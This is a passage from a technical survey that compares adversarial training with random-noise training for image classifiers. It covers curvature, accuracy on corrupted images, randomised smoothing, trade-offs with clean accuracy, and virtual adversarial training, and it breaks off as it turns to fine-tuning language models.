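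The adversarial curves also move in opposite directions, which the loss function does not fully explain. The step size is a likely cause. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, the eigenvalues stayed small for 100 epochs at a constant step size and rose only after the first cut. The rise was milder when the schedule had one cut instead of two. Feng and Paudice never cut the step size during a run, so they could not have seen a rise of this kind. The two results may be compatible, since sharpness could fall while the step size is constant and rise again when a cut raises its ceiling. To test this, one could cut the step size in the full-batch experiments after the decline has begun, or continue the mini-batch experiments without any cut.

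Batch size seems to matter less, at least over the range that Xu and Zhang tried. The eigenvalues followed similar paths for batches of between 64 and 256 images, although the noise in the gradients changed by orders of magnitude. These results don't show what happens without mini-batch noise, since even 256 images are only about 0.5% of the training set. Momentum raises the stability boundary from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$, but neither study measured its effect separately.

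The strength of the attack alone is also unlikely to explain the conflict. The $\varepsilon$ values in the main L∞ experiments of Feng and Paudice fall within the range that Xu and Zhang covered, and switching from FGSM to PGD did not remove the decline. The amount of data could matter more. A network can fit 1,000 attacked images in four classes far more easily than 50,000 in ten, and in the two-parameter example the sharpness falls as the adversarial loss approaches zero. The subsets of 600 and 800 images are too close in size to the set of 1,000 to test this.

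The plots of Yamada and colleagues are harder to compare with either study because they show the average effect of random weight changes, with the attack adapted to each change and filter normalisation applied. Xu and Zhang, like Feng and Paudice, report raw eigenvalues, which are open to the rescaling objection. Xu and Zhang also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. In layers followed by normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged but makes the raw loss sharper, so some of the change in their eigenvalues could be due to the size of the weights.

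## Controlled comparisons: robustness to attacks and to random corruption

Most of the curvature measurements above compare adversarial training only with ordinary training. The studies that also train networks on random noise measure accuracy rather than curvature, either under attack or on images degraded by noise, blur or fog. Adversarial training protects against attacks far better than noise training does. Against random corruption, the two methods perform similarly on average, and both make networks worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast images.

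### Random noise as a control on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons, on handwritten digits. They trained a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM inputs with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. As controls, they trained networks on inputs perturbed by random corners of the cube or by uniform noise within it. They attacked every network with FGSM.

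| Training | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% |
| Random corners | 86.2% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 17.9% |

As the $\sqrt d$ argument predicts, training on random corners gained only 3 points, compared with more than 70 for adversarial training, even though the corners match the attack in both length and bound.

The comparison is less tightly controlled than it looks, because Goodfellow and colleagues do not restate $\varepsilon$ for the control networks or say whether they were as large as the adversarially trained one, which had 1,600 units per layer instead of the original 240. The 17.9% error also overstates the adversarially trained network's robustness. Adversarial images built against the *ordinary* network gave it an error of 19.6%, slightly more than images built against the network itself. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should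 do at least as well as one that uses another network's, so FGSM was not finding the worst perturbations. None of these problems could plausibly eliminate the gap of nearly 70 points, but a stronger attack would have narrowed it.

### From errors in noise to the distance of an attack

In a linear classifier, accuracy under Gaussian noise determines exactly how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Suppose that a clean image lies at distance $D$ from the decision boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this part is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise therefore causes an error with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

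$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies are about 5.5 from the clean image, more than 20 times as far.

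They tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, both for networks with ordinary training and for those trained on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, with errors further away than its accuracy in noise would imply.

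The formula also shows how little margin training on random noise provides. For the nearest error to be at least 0.5 away from an image, a common L2 bound, a linear classifier must misclassify fewer than one in three million noisy copies of it at $\sigma = 0.1$. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ford and colleagues saw only about 200 noisy copies of each image in training.

One could instead require a low loss on all but a small share $\rho$ of random shifts. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this middle ground between average-case and worst-case performance probabilistic robustness. For a linear score in the dimension of CIFAR-10, it is much closer to the average case than to the worst case. With Gaussian noise and $\rho = 0.01$, the loss must stay low when the noise reduces the margin by up to $2.33\,\sigma\|w\|_2$. An L2 attack of the same length as the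 noise reduces the margin by $55\,\sigma\|w\|_2$.

Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier makes errors on a share $\mu < \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, this distance is 0.23. Making a network robust to attacks on noisy images therefore requires making it accurate on them too.

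However, this theorem applies only to attacks that start from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. A classifier that was wrong only beyond distance 5.7 from a clean CIFAR-10 image would also misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, but its nearest error would be 25 times as far from the clean image as the linear formula predicts.

Ford and colleagues found a real network that breaks the link between the two kinds of robustness, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. It was much worse in noise than an ordinary one:

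| MNIST test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random smooth distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the network had learned to threshold its input. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, so rounding at one half undoes any shift of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ it pushes about 5% of pixels across the threshold, which rounding then flips to the opposite value. A network can therefore become robust to a bounded attack through a method that relies on the bound and may not help against other kinds of noise.

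### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

The standard test for photographs is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it to compare the public adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues (L∞, 8/255) with wide residual networks they trained on Gaussian noise. They drew the noise level at random between zero and an upper limit of 0.1 or 0.4. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues repeated the comparison with the limit of 0.1 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). The table gives their accuracies, averaged over the five severities. The first two rows are also averaged over the corruptions of the given type.

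| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 64.1% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| Blur (5 types) | 75.1% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| All 15 types | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Noise training has its clearest advantage on noise, which is close to the perturbations it trains on. Adversarial training did not target random noise, but it still raised accuracy on noise by almost 14 points.

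Neither paper matched the size of the perturbations. At the average noise level of 0.05, the Gaussian noise has a norm of about 2.8, which is 1.6 times the distance from the center of the attack cube to a corner. The size matters more than the kind of training. Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy on corrupted images of 81.2% after training with noise up to 0.1 and 80.9% after adversarial training. Training with noise up to 0.4 gave 74.7%, below the 76.3% of ordinary training. They tested adversarial training at a single $\varepsilon$, so its best accuracy on corrupted images could be higher.

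The ranking also depends on how one averages the errors. Yin and colleagues report a second summary, the mean corruption error, which divides each network's error on a corruption by the ordinary network's error and then averages these ratios. Noise training scores 98 and adversarial training 108, where ordinary training scores 100 and lower is better. Adversarial training does worse than ordinary training by this measure because the ratios give most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. For example, adversarial training raises the error on brightness changes from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6.

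Small differences in the table mean little, since separate training runs vary by several points. Both papers trained the same kind of network on the same range of noise, yet one noise-trained network scored 77.2% on motion blur and the other 71.6%. The ordinary networks scored 82.3% and 92.2% on contrast, so adversarial training appears to lower accuracy on that corruption by 5 points in one paper and 15 in the other, although the adversarially trained networks scored 77.0% in both. The drops in accuracy on fog are too large for such variation to explain.

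Noise training does much more damage at the highest severity than on average. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, Ford and colleagues measured accuracies of 85.7% for ordinary training, 55.3% for adversarial training and 19.4% for noise training. A plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, and a network trained on noise has learned to ignore small differences.

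Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained network to compare on ImageNet, but they found that the gains from noise training can be fragile. Training an Inception network on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.4 raised its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the benchmark's published files, which store the same noisy images with JPEG compression, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The network had apparently adapted to details of the noise that compression changes, though people can barely see the difference.

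More recent work suggests that the schedule of the noise matters as well. When Wiemann and colleagues interleaved one epoch of Gaussian noise with every five clean ones, the mean corruption error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 fell from 52.6% to 47.5%. With the noise corruptions excluded from the test, the error still fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. They did not compare the noise with adversarial training, but they did compare it with SAM, which trains against harmful shifts of the weights. On CIFAR-100, SAM alone barely changed the corruption error (52.3%). On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, SAM lowered the error from 69.5% to 63.9%, while Gaussian noise lowered it to 66.1%. Training for flat weights and training on noisy inputs therefore do not reliably substitute for each other.

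### Low and high image frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern of gains and losses by the spatial frequencies that each network relies on. An image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the fine detail but leaves the broad areas readable, so training on noise encourages a network to rely on the broad areas.

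Linear regression shows the effect exactly. If the input consists of uncorrelated components, noise training multiplies the weight on a component of variance $v$ by

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$, a component with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 0.001 keeps 9%. L2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression, so it should also shrink low-variance components more. The formula doesn't predict this for the L∞ attacks used to train the network in these tests, so their effect has to be measured.

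Yin and colleagues added waves of L2 norm 4 to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the errors. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise of L2 norm 8 restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies, which fits the losses in the table.

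Yin and colleagues also tested the frequency explanation for low-frequency corruption, by training a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have improved accuracy on foggy images, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the densest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad areas, because broad areas hold more of what it needs to recognise the object. The frequency explanation therefore works well for high-frequency corruption but poorly for low-frequency corruption.

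When Yin and colleagues attacked the ordinary network with PGD, the successful perturbations were spread across all frequencies. On the adversarially trained network, they were concentrated at low frequencies. Adversarial robustness therefore requires more than filtering out fine detail, which would still leave an attacker many low-frequency perturbations to use.

### Noise at test time

A trainer can add noise to the inputs during training, and a user can add it again when the network is in use. These steps have different effects, but reports of "noise as a defence" often combine them.

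Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tried adding noise only at test time. They attacked ordinary networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest harmful change to the image, until accuracy fell to zero. Adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the attacked images restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Lossy compression worked equally well, and only the size of the distortion seemed to matter.

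This recovery is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that looks for the smallest shift stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can move the image back across. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian were on average about ten times higher at such adversarial images than at the original ones. An attacker who knows about the noise can remove the benefit by moving the image further past the boundary. A single adjustment that assumed Laplace noise cut the accuracy of the Gaussian defence to 23.8%, and unlimited adjustments cut it to zero.

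Networks that were also trained with the noise were more robust. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested RobustNet, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and before every convolutional layer, during both training and inference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they compared it with adversarial training that used 7-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training did better against PGD, while RobustNet did better against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

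RobustNet's advantage over adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack minimises the L2 length of the perturbation, while the adversarial training was for L∞ shifts. RobustNet's random layers also give the attacker a noisy gradient. When Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged the gradient over 10 draws of the noise at each step of PGD, RobustNet's accuracy fell by about a further 10%. They conclude that part of its apparent robustness comes from hiding the gradient. Adding noise only at the input, as in the noise training of the earlier sections, was less effective than adding it in all layers.

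### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. This vote makes noise at test time much more useful because it gives a guarantee against every attack within an L2 radius.

Suppose that a share $p > \tfrac12$ of the Gaussian-noised copies of $x$ receive the label A. An attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. How far $p$ can fall depends on where the inputs with other labels lie. The worst arrangement puts them all on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, because that is where the shifted cloud gains the most weight relative to the original one. In that case the share becomes

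$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and any other arrangement leaves it at least as high. Label A therefore keeps its majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to the nearest error, with $\mu = 1-p$. It is exact for a single network only if the decision boundary is flat, but it gives a guaranteed minimum distance for the vote with any network.

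The majority vote provides the guarantee because small regions of error barely affect it. A noise-trained network may have an adversarial example very close to $x$, in a region so small that random draws almost never land there. An attacker can find that region if the network classifies $x$ directly, but it changes only a negligible share of the votes when the network classifies noisy copies of $x$ and takes the majority.

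Training on noise provides the high $p$ needed for a large radius. The guarantee also holds for a network with ordinary training, but such a network misclassifies so many noisy copies that the radius is usually small or zero. Voting lowers accuracy further if the network misclassifies most copies. With 101 votes, a network that is right on 60% of copies returns the correct answer about 98% of the time, and one that is right on 40% does so about 2% of the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan saw this with RobustNet, where averaging several noisy passes raised accuracy under weak attacks and lowered it under strong ones.

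Measurements by Ford and colleagues indicate roughly what radii noise training can support. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand. The other 60% or so had a lower rate, so the vote on those images would be safe against any L2 shift up to $3.09\sigma$, or about 0.31. The L2 norm of an L∞ attack can be $\sqrt d$ times its L∞ bound, so the guarantee covers L∞ attacks only up to about 1.4/255.

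A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also lowers $p$. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested wide residual networks at the same noise level, average test accuracy in noise was 90.4% at $\sigma = 0.075$, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. Accuracy on the noisy training images stayed above 99%, so the networks could fit them but had trouble generalising to new images.

The number of votes also limits the certified radius, because the user has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of $2.46\sigma$. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to $3.81\sigma$. Each certified prediction therefore needs many passes through the network. An adversarially trained network needs only one pass per prediction but offers no such guarantee.

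Adversarial training can be added to this scheme. Salman and colleagues (2019) attacked the smoothed classifier during training, rather than the single network. They searched for the shift that most damages the average prediction over many noisy copies of an image, then trained the network on noisy copies of the shifted image. According to Dziedzic and Krishnan, this combination gave the best provable robustness of its time. Random noise and adversarial shifts complement each other here, since the noise supplies the guarantee and the adversarial shifts can enlarge the radius within which it applies.

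### Noise with a chosen shape

All the noise so far has the same variance in every direction. Since most random directions hardly affect the loss, noise concentrated in the sensitive directions might be more effective for the same total variance. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), using a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked a trained network, recorded the changes in the second convolutional layer's activations, and computed the covariance matrix of these changes. They then injected Gaussian noise with that covariance into the layer, froze the weights up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images. They kept the noise on during testing.

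For comparison, they used noise that kept only the separate variance of each unit and noise that was the same for all units. They scaled all three to the same average variance, so only the shape differed. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, the accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.16$ were:

| Noise in the second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full covariance | 33% |
| Separate variances only | 8% |
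| Same variance for all units | 4% |
| None | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 55% for the full covariance at almost the same $\varepsilon$, but elsewhere it reports 54% to 55% for $\varepsilon = 0.10$, so the 55% probably belongs to $\varepsilon = 0.10$.) The advantage depended on the layer. In the first convolutional layer at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, noise with separate variances gave 56%, and the other two shapes gave about 50%.

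Random input noise can also give the covariance a useful shape. When Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from images with random Gaussian noise instead of attacked images, accuracy under AutoPGD was slightly lower at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ (69% compared with 72%) and higher at $\varepsilon = 0.18$ (33% compared with 25%). The two sources probably work about equally well because the early layers amplify some input directions more than others. Noise that is equally strong in every input direction is therefore stretched, by the time it reaches the second layer, along the directions to which the network is sensitive.

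Adversarial training still did better, reaching 74% under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ compared with 57% for the full-covariance noise. Part of this gap may arise because adversarial training adjusted all the weights, while the noise method adjusted only those after the noisy layer. But the true gap could also be larger, because noise that stays on during testing can make an attack look weaker than it is, as happened with RobustNet, unless the attacker averages over draws of the noise.

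Preble and colleagues also tested adding plain Gaussian noise to the input, both in training and in use. With $\sigma = 0.45$, it generally protected better than the shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. This noise typically has length 12.6 on a 784-pixel image, about 4.5 times the longest shift that an L∞ attack of 0.1 allows. Training with noise can thus provide some resistance to attacks, but here it needed perturbations much longer than the attacks themselves.

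## Controlled comparisons: accuracy on unperturbed data

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy when the attack is strong and training data are plentiful, but it can raise clean accuracy when examples are few or the perturbation is small. In simple models, adding random noise of the same length to the training inputs has almost no effect on clean accuracy.

### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

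With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03\,y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

An L∞ adversary that can move every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03\,y$ to $-0.03\,y$, its mean in the other class. This reduces the accuracy of the averaging classifier from 99.87% to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its accuracy of 95%, because that feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

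Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

which is $19\delta$ here. A clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. It does depend on the strong feature being imperfect and on the attack being large enough to reverse the weak ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the averaging classifier still gets 97.7% right.

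The paper does not analyse random noise in this model. If we fit the weights by squared error, training with noise is exactly ridge regression, so the calculation is short. The attack has a Euclidean length of about 6, which is also the typical length of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.06$ in each feature.

| Training (squared error) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.06$ |
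|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 6.2% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 99.6% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.06$ | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Noise of the same length as the attack has almost no effect, since it raises the variance of each weak feature only from 1 to 1.0036. Much longer noise moves the weights away from the robust solution and towards the weak features, because it averages out over 10,000 weak features but not in a single strong one. So in this model, noise training neither reduces clean accuracy nor protects against the attack.

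Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put weight only on strongly correlated ones. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

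### The trade-off curve in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the curve of best possible trade-offs between clean and adversarial error. The inputs have $p$ independent standard normal features, the target is $\theta_0^\top x$ plus normal noise, and the attack has an L2 bound. With unlimited data, the weights at every point on the curve are the true weights multiplied by a factor of at most one, $s\,\theta_0$ with $s \le 1$.

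If we measure errors in units where the signal and the target noise both have variance 1, their formulas for the mean squared errors become

$$R_{\text{clean}} = 1 + (1-s)^2, \qquad R_{\text{adv}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon^2 s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon s\sqrt{R_{\text{clean}}} .$$

The last term is the average of the product $2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2$ from the adversarial regression loss, and $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ enters because it is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the curve includes these points:

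| Shrinkage $s$ | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Going from $s = 1$ to $s = 0.8$ gives about two thirds of the possible reduction in adversarial error and raises clean error by only 4%. Getting the remaining third raises clean error by another 19 points. The first step raises clean error less because clean error is flat near its minimum at $s = 1$, while adversarial error has a nonzero slope there.

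Adversarial training reaches this curve as the number of examples per feature grows. Noise training does too, by a calculation that is not in the paper: with unlimited data, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per feature gives $s = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The two methods can reach the same points on the curve, but with very different perturbation lengths. With 1,000 features, noise as long as the attack has $\sigma^2 = 0.00025$ and gives $s = 0.99975$, while $s = 0.52$ requires noise about 60 times as long as the attack. The agreement also depends on equally scaled features and an L2 bound on the attack. No amount of noise reproduces the L1 penalty of an L∞ attack.

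With limited data, shrinking the weights can reduce clean error because it reduces overfitting. Javanmard and colleagues computed the clean error of adversarially trained models for different ratios of examples to features. With fewer examples than features, small and moderate values of $\varepsilon$ lowered clean error, and the drop was steeper when the number of examples was closer to the number of features. With ten examples per feature, clean error barely changed at small $\varepsilon$ and then rose quickly as $\varepsilon$ increased.

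Noise training can match or beat adversarial training on clean error in this setting. If the true weights are drawn from a normal distribution, as in the paper's simulations of clean error, ridge regression with the right penalty has the lowest expected clean error of any method that uses the same data. In the units above, the best noise variance per feature is $p/n$ for $n$ examples, which gives $\sigma = 0.71$ with two examples per feature and $\sigma = 0.32$ with ten. As the amount of data grows without limit, the best $\sigma$ and the best $\varepsilon$ for clean error both go to zero.

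### Noise that decreases during training

Constant noise shifts the solution, so the best noise level falls to zero as data accumulate. A trainer can also use noise only to find a good solution, reducing the noise during training. Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* that this works for models of the form $\phi(w^\top x)$, where $\phi$ is a known function that never decreases. "Robustly" in the title refers to arbitrary errors in the labels, not to perturbed inputs.

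Their algorithm replaces each input $x$ by

$$\tilde x = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z ,$$

where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise, and keeps the label. The factor $\rho$ shrinks the original input so that $\tilde x$ has the same standard normal distribution as $x$.

The noise helps most when $\phi$ is nearly a step, because the slope $\phi'$ is then close to zero outside a thin band of inputs. Training gets useful information about the direction of the true weights $w^*$ mainly from inputs that lie both in the band around the current boundary and in the band around the true one. If the current weights point in the wrong direction, these bands overlap very little, and label errors can outweigh the useful information from the overlap. Noise widens the band that the algorithm uses. The ideal setting is $\rho = \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the current and the true weights.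 This gives $\rho = 0.5$ at 60 degrees, where most of the input is noise, and $\rho = 0.985$ at 10 degrees. Since $\theta$ is unknown during training, the algorithm lowers the noise on a schedule as the direction improves.

For any $\phi$ with bounded slope, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and its squared error is at most a constant times that of the best such model, plus a chosen tolerance. The constant doesn't depend on the dimension, the slope or the length of the weight vector. Earlier efficient methods achieved a constant factor only for a much smaller class of functions. The algorithm keeps the length of the weight vector fixed while it searches for the direction, which avoids the shrinkage that noise causes in ridge regression. The proof requires normally distributed inputs and a good starting direction, which the algorithm finds by first solving a simpler classification problem.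 Zarifis and colleagues call this kind of augmentation a wild card that can also harm learning, so the theorem doesn't justify adding noise in general.

### The cost in image classifiers

The dependence on the amount of data also appears in networks. Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on subsets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On the full MNIST training set, small perturbations still did no harm: clean accuracy was 99.31% after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training at an L∞ bound of 0.1, and 97.37% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 every bound they tried had a cost:

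| L∞ bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images recovered part of the lost clean accuracy. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

These figures date from 2018, but adversarial training at 8/255 still lowers clean accuracy by a large amount. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods for reducing this drop and measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 82.9% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy with plain PGD training, and 83.7% and 47.9% with the paper's own method. After ordinary training, Yamada and colleagues measured 93.9%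 clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 94.9%, so the drop with the new method is still about 10 or 11 points. For a wide residual network the drop is about 7 points, from the 94.6% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured after ordinary training to 87.5% with the new method. Both estimates are rough because the ordinary networks come from other papers with different training settings.

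Part of the drop in clean accuracy appears avoidable. Wang and colleagues identified training images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could push across the decision boundary. Reducing the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255, or removing them, barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images sharply reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It also adds a penalty that makes predictions change evenly between two attacked versions of an image.

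The gain over plain PGD training is about one point in each measure, so most of the drop in accuracy on unperturbed data remains. This fits the weak-feature model, where some of the drop is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove that the same is true for photographs. A better method or more data could still reduce the drop.

### Virtual adversarial training and its random control

Some adversarial methods are designed to improve accuracy on clean data. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), introduced by Miyato and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures how much the model's predictions change under the small input shift that changes them most. It needs no labels, so VAT can also use unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues also tested a control, random perturbation training, which replaces that shift with a random one of length $\varepsilon$. The table gives test errors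 on clean images.

| Task | Labelled images | Ordinary | Random shifts | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, rest unlabelled | 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, rest unlabelled | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, rest unlabelled | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, rest unlabelled | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

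VAT and random shifts both beat ordinary training wherever the table includes it, and VAT beat random shifts on every task. With 100 labelled digits, the error also varied much more between runs for random shifts, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points compared with 0.03 for VAT.

Random perturbations give noisier gradients than virtual adversarial training (VAT), but this explains only part of the difference in accuracy. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every step, which removed VAT's advantage in gradient noise early in training. They also gave the random penalty its best weight, seven times that of VAT, but accuracy was still lower than with VAT.

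The $\sqrt d$ argument also suggests why VAT helps more than random perturbation when labels are few. With few labels, a network does well if its decision boundary runs through the gaps between groups of similar images. Suppose the boundary passes at distance 1 from an unlabelled digit. A VAT shift of length 2, the size that worked best on MNIST, can cross it, so the penalty pushes the boundary away. A random shift of the same length typically moves the digit only 0.07 towards the boundary and has little effect on its predicted label.

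Adversarial shifts lower clean error here but raise it in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. The results agree on MNIST, where adversarial training with labels also reduced the error in Miyato and colleagues' tests, to 0.79% with an L∞ bound and 0.71% with an L2 bound. The linear model also predicts a benefit from regularisation specifically on the tasks with few labels.

The gain on the full CIFAR-10 training set needs another explanation. The size of the shift is probably not the reason, because the best $\varepsilon$ in the tests with 4,000 labels produced CIFAR-10 images that Miyato and colleagues describe as close to total corruption. But VAT constrains the network less than PGD training does. It keeps the clean loss at full weight, and on a shifted image it penalizes only changes from the network's current prediction, which may be uncertain. It also finds the direction of the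 shift in a single step, using the curvature at the clean image. A network can keep this penalty low without being robust to the worst shift of that length, as can also happen with FGSM training. Shifts larger than the best $\varepsilon$ raised the clean error again.

### Fine-tuning language models

Methods for text perturb embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words or word fragments, because a word itself cannot be changed by a small amount. Two adversarial methods from 2019, FreeLB and SMART, improved the fine-tuning of pretrained models this way. FreeLB trains on the perturbed embeddings that raise the loss most, while SMART, like VAT, penalises the largest change in the predictions.

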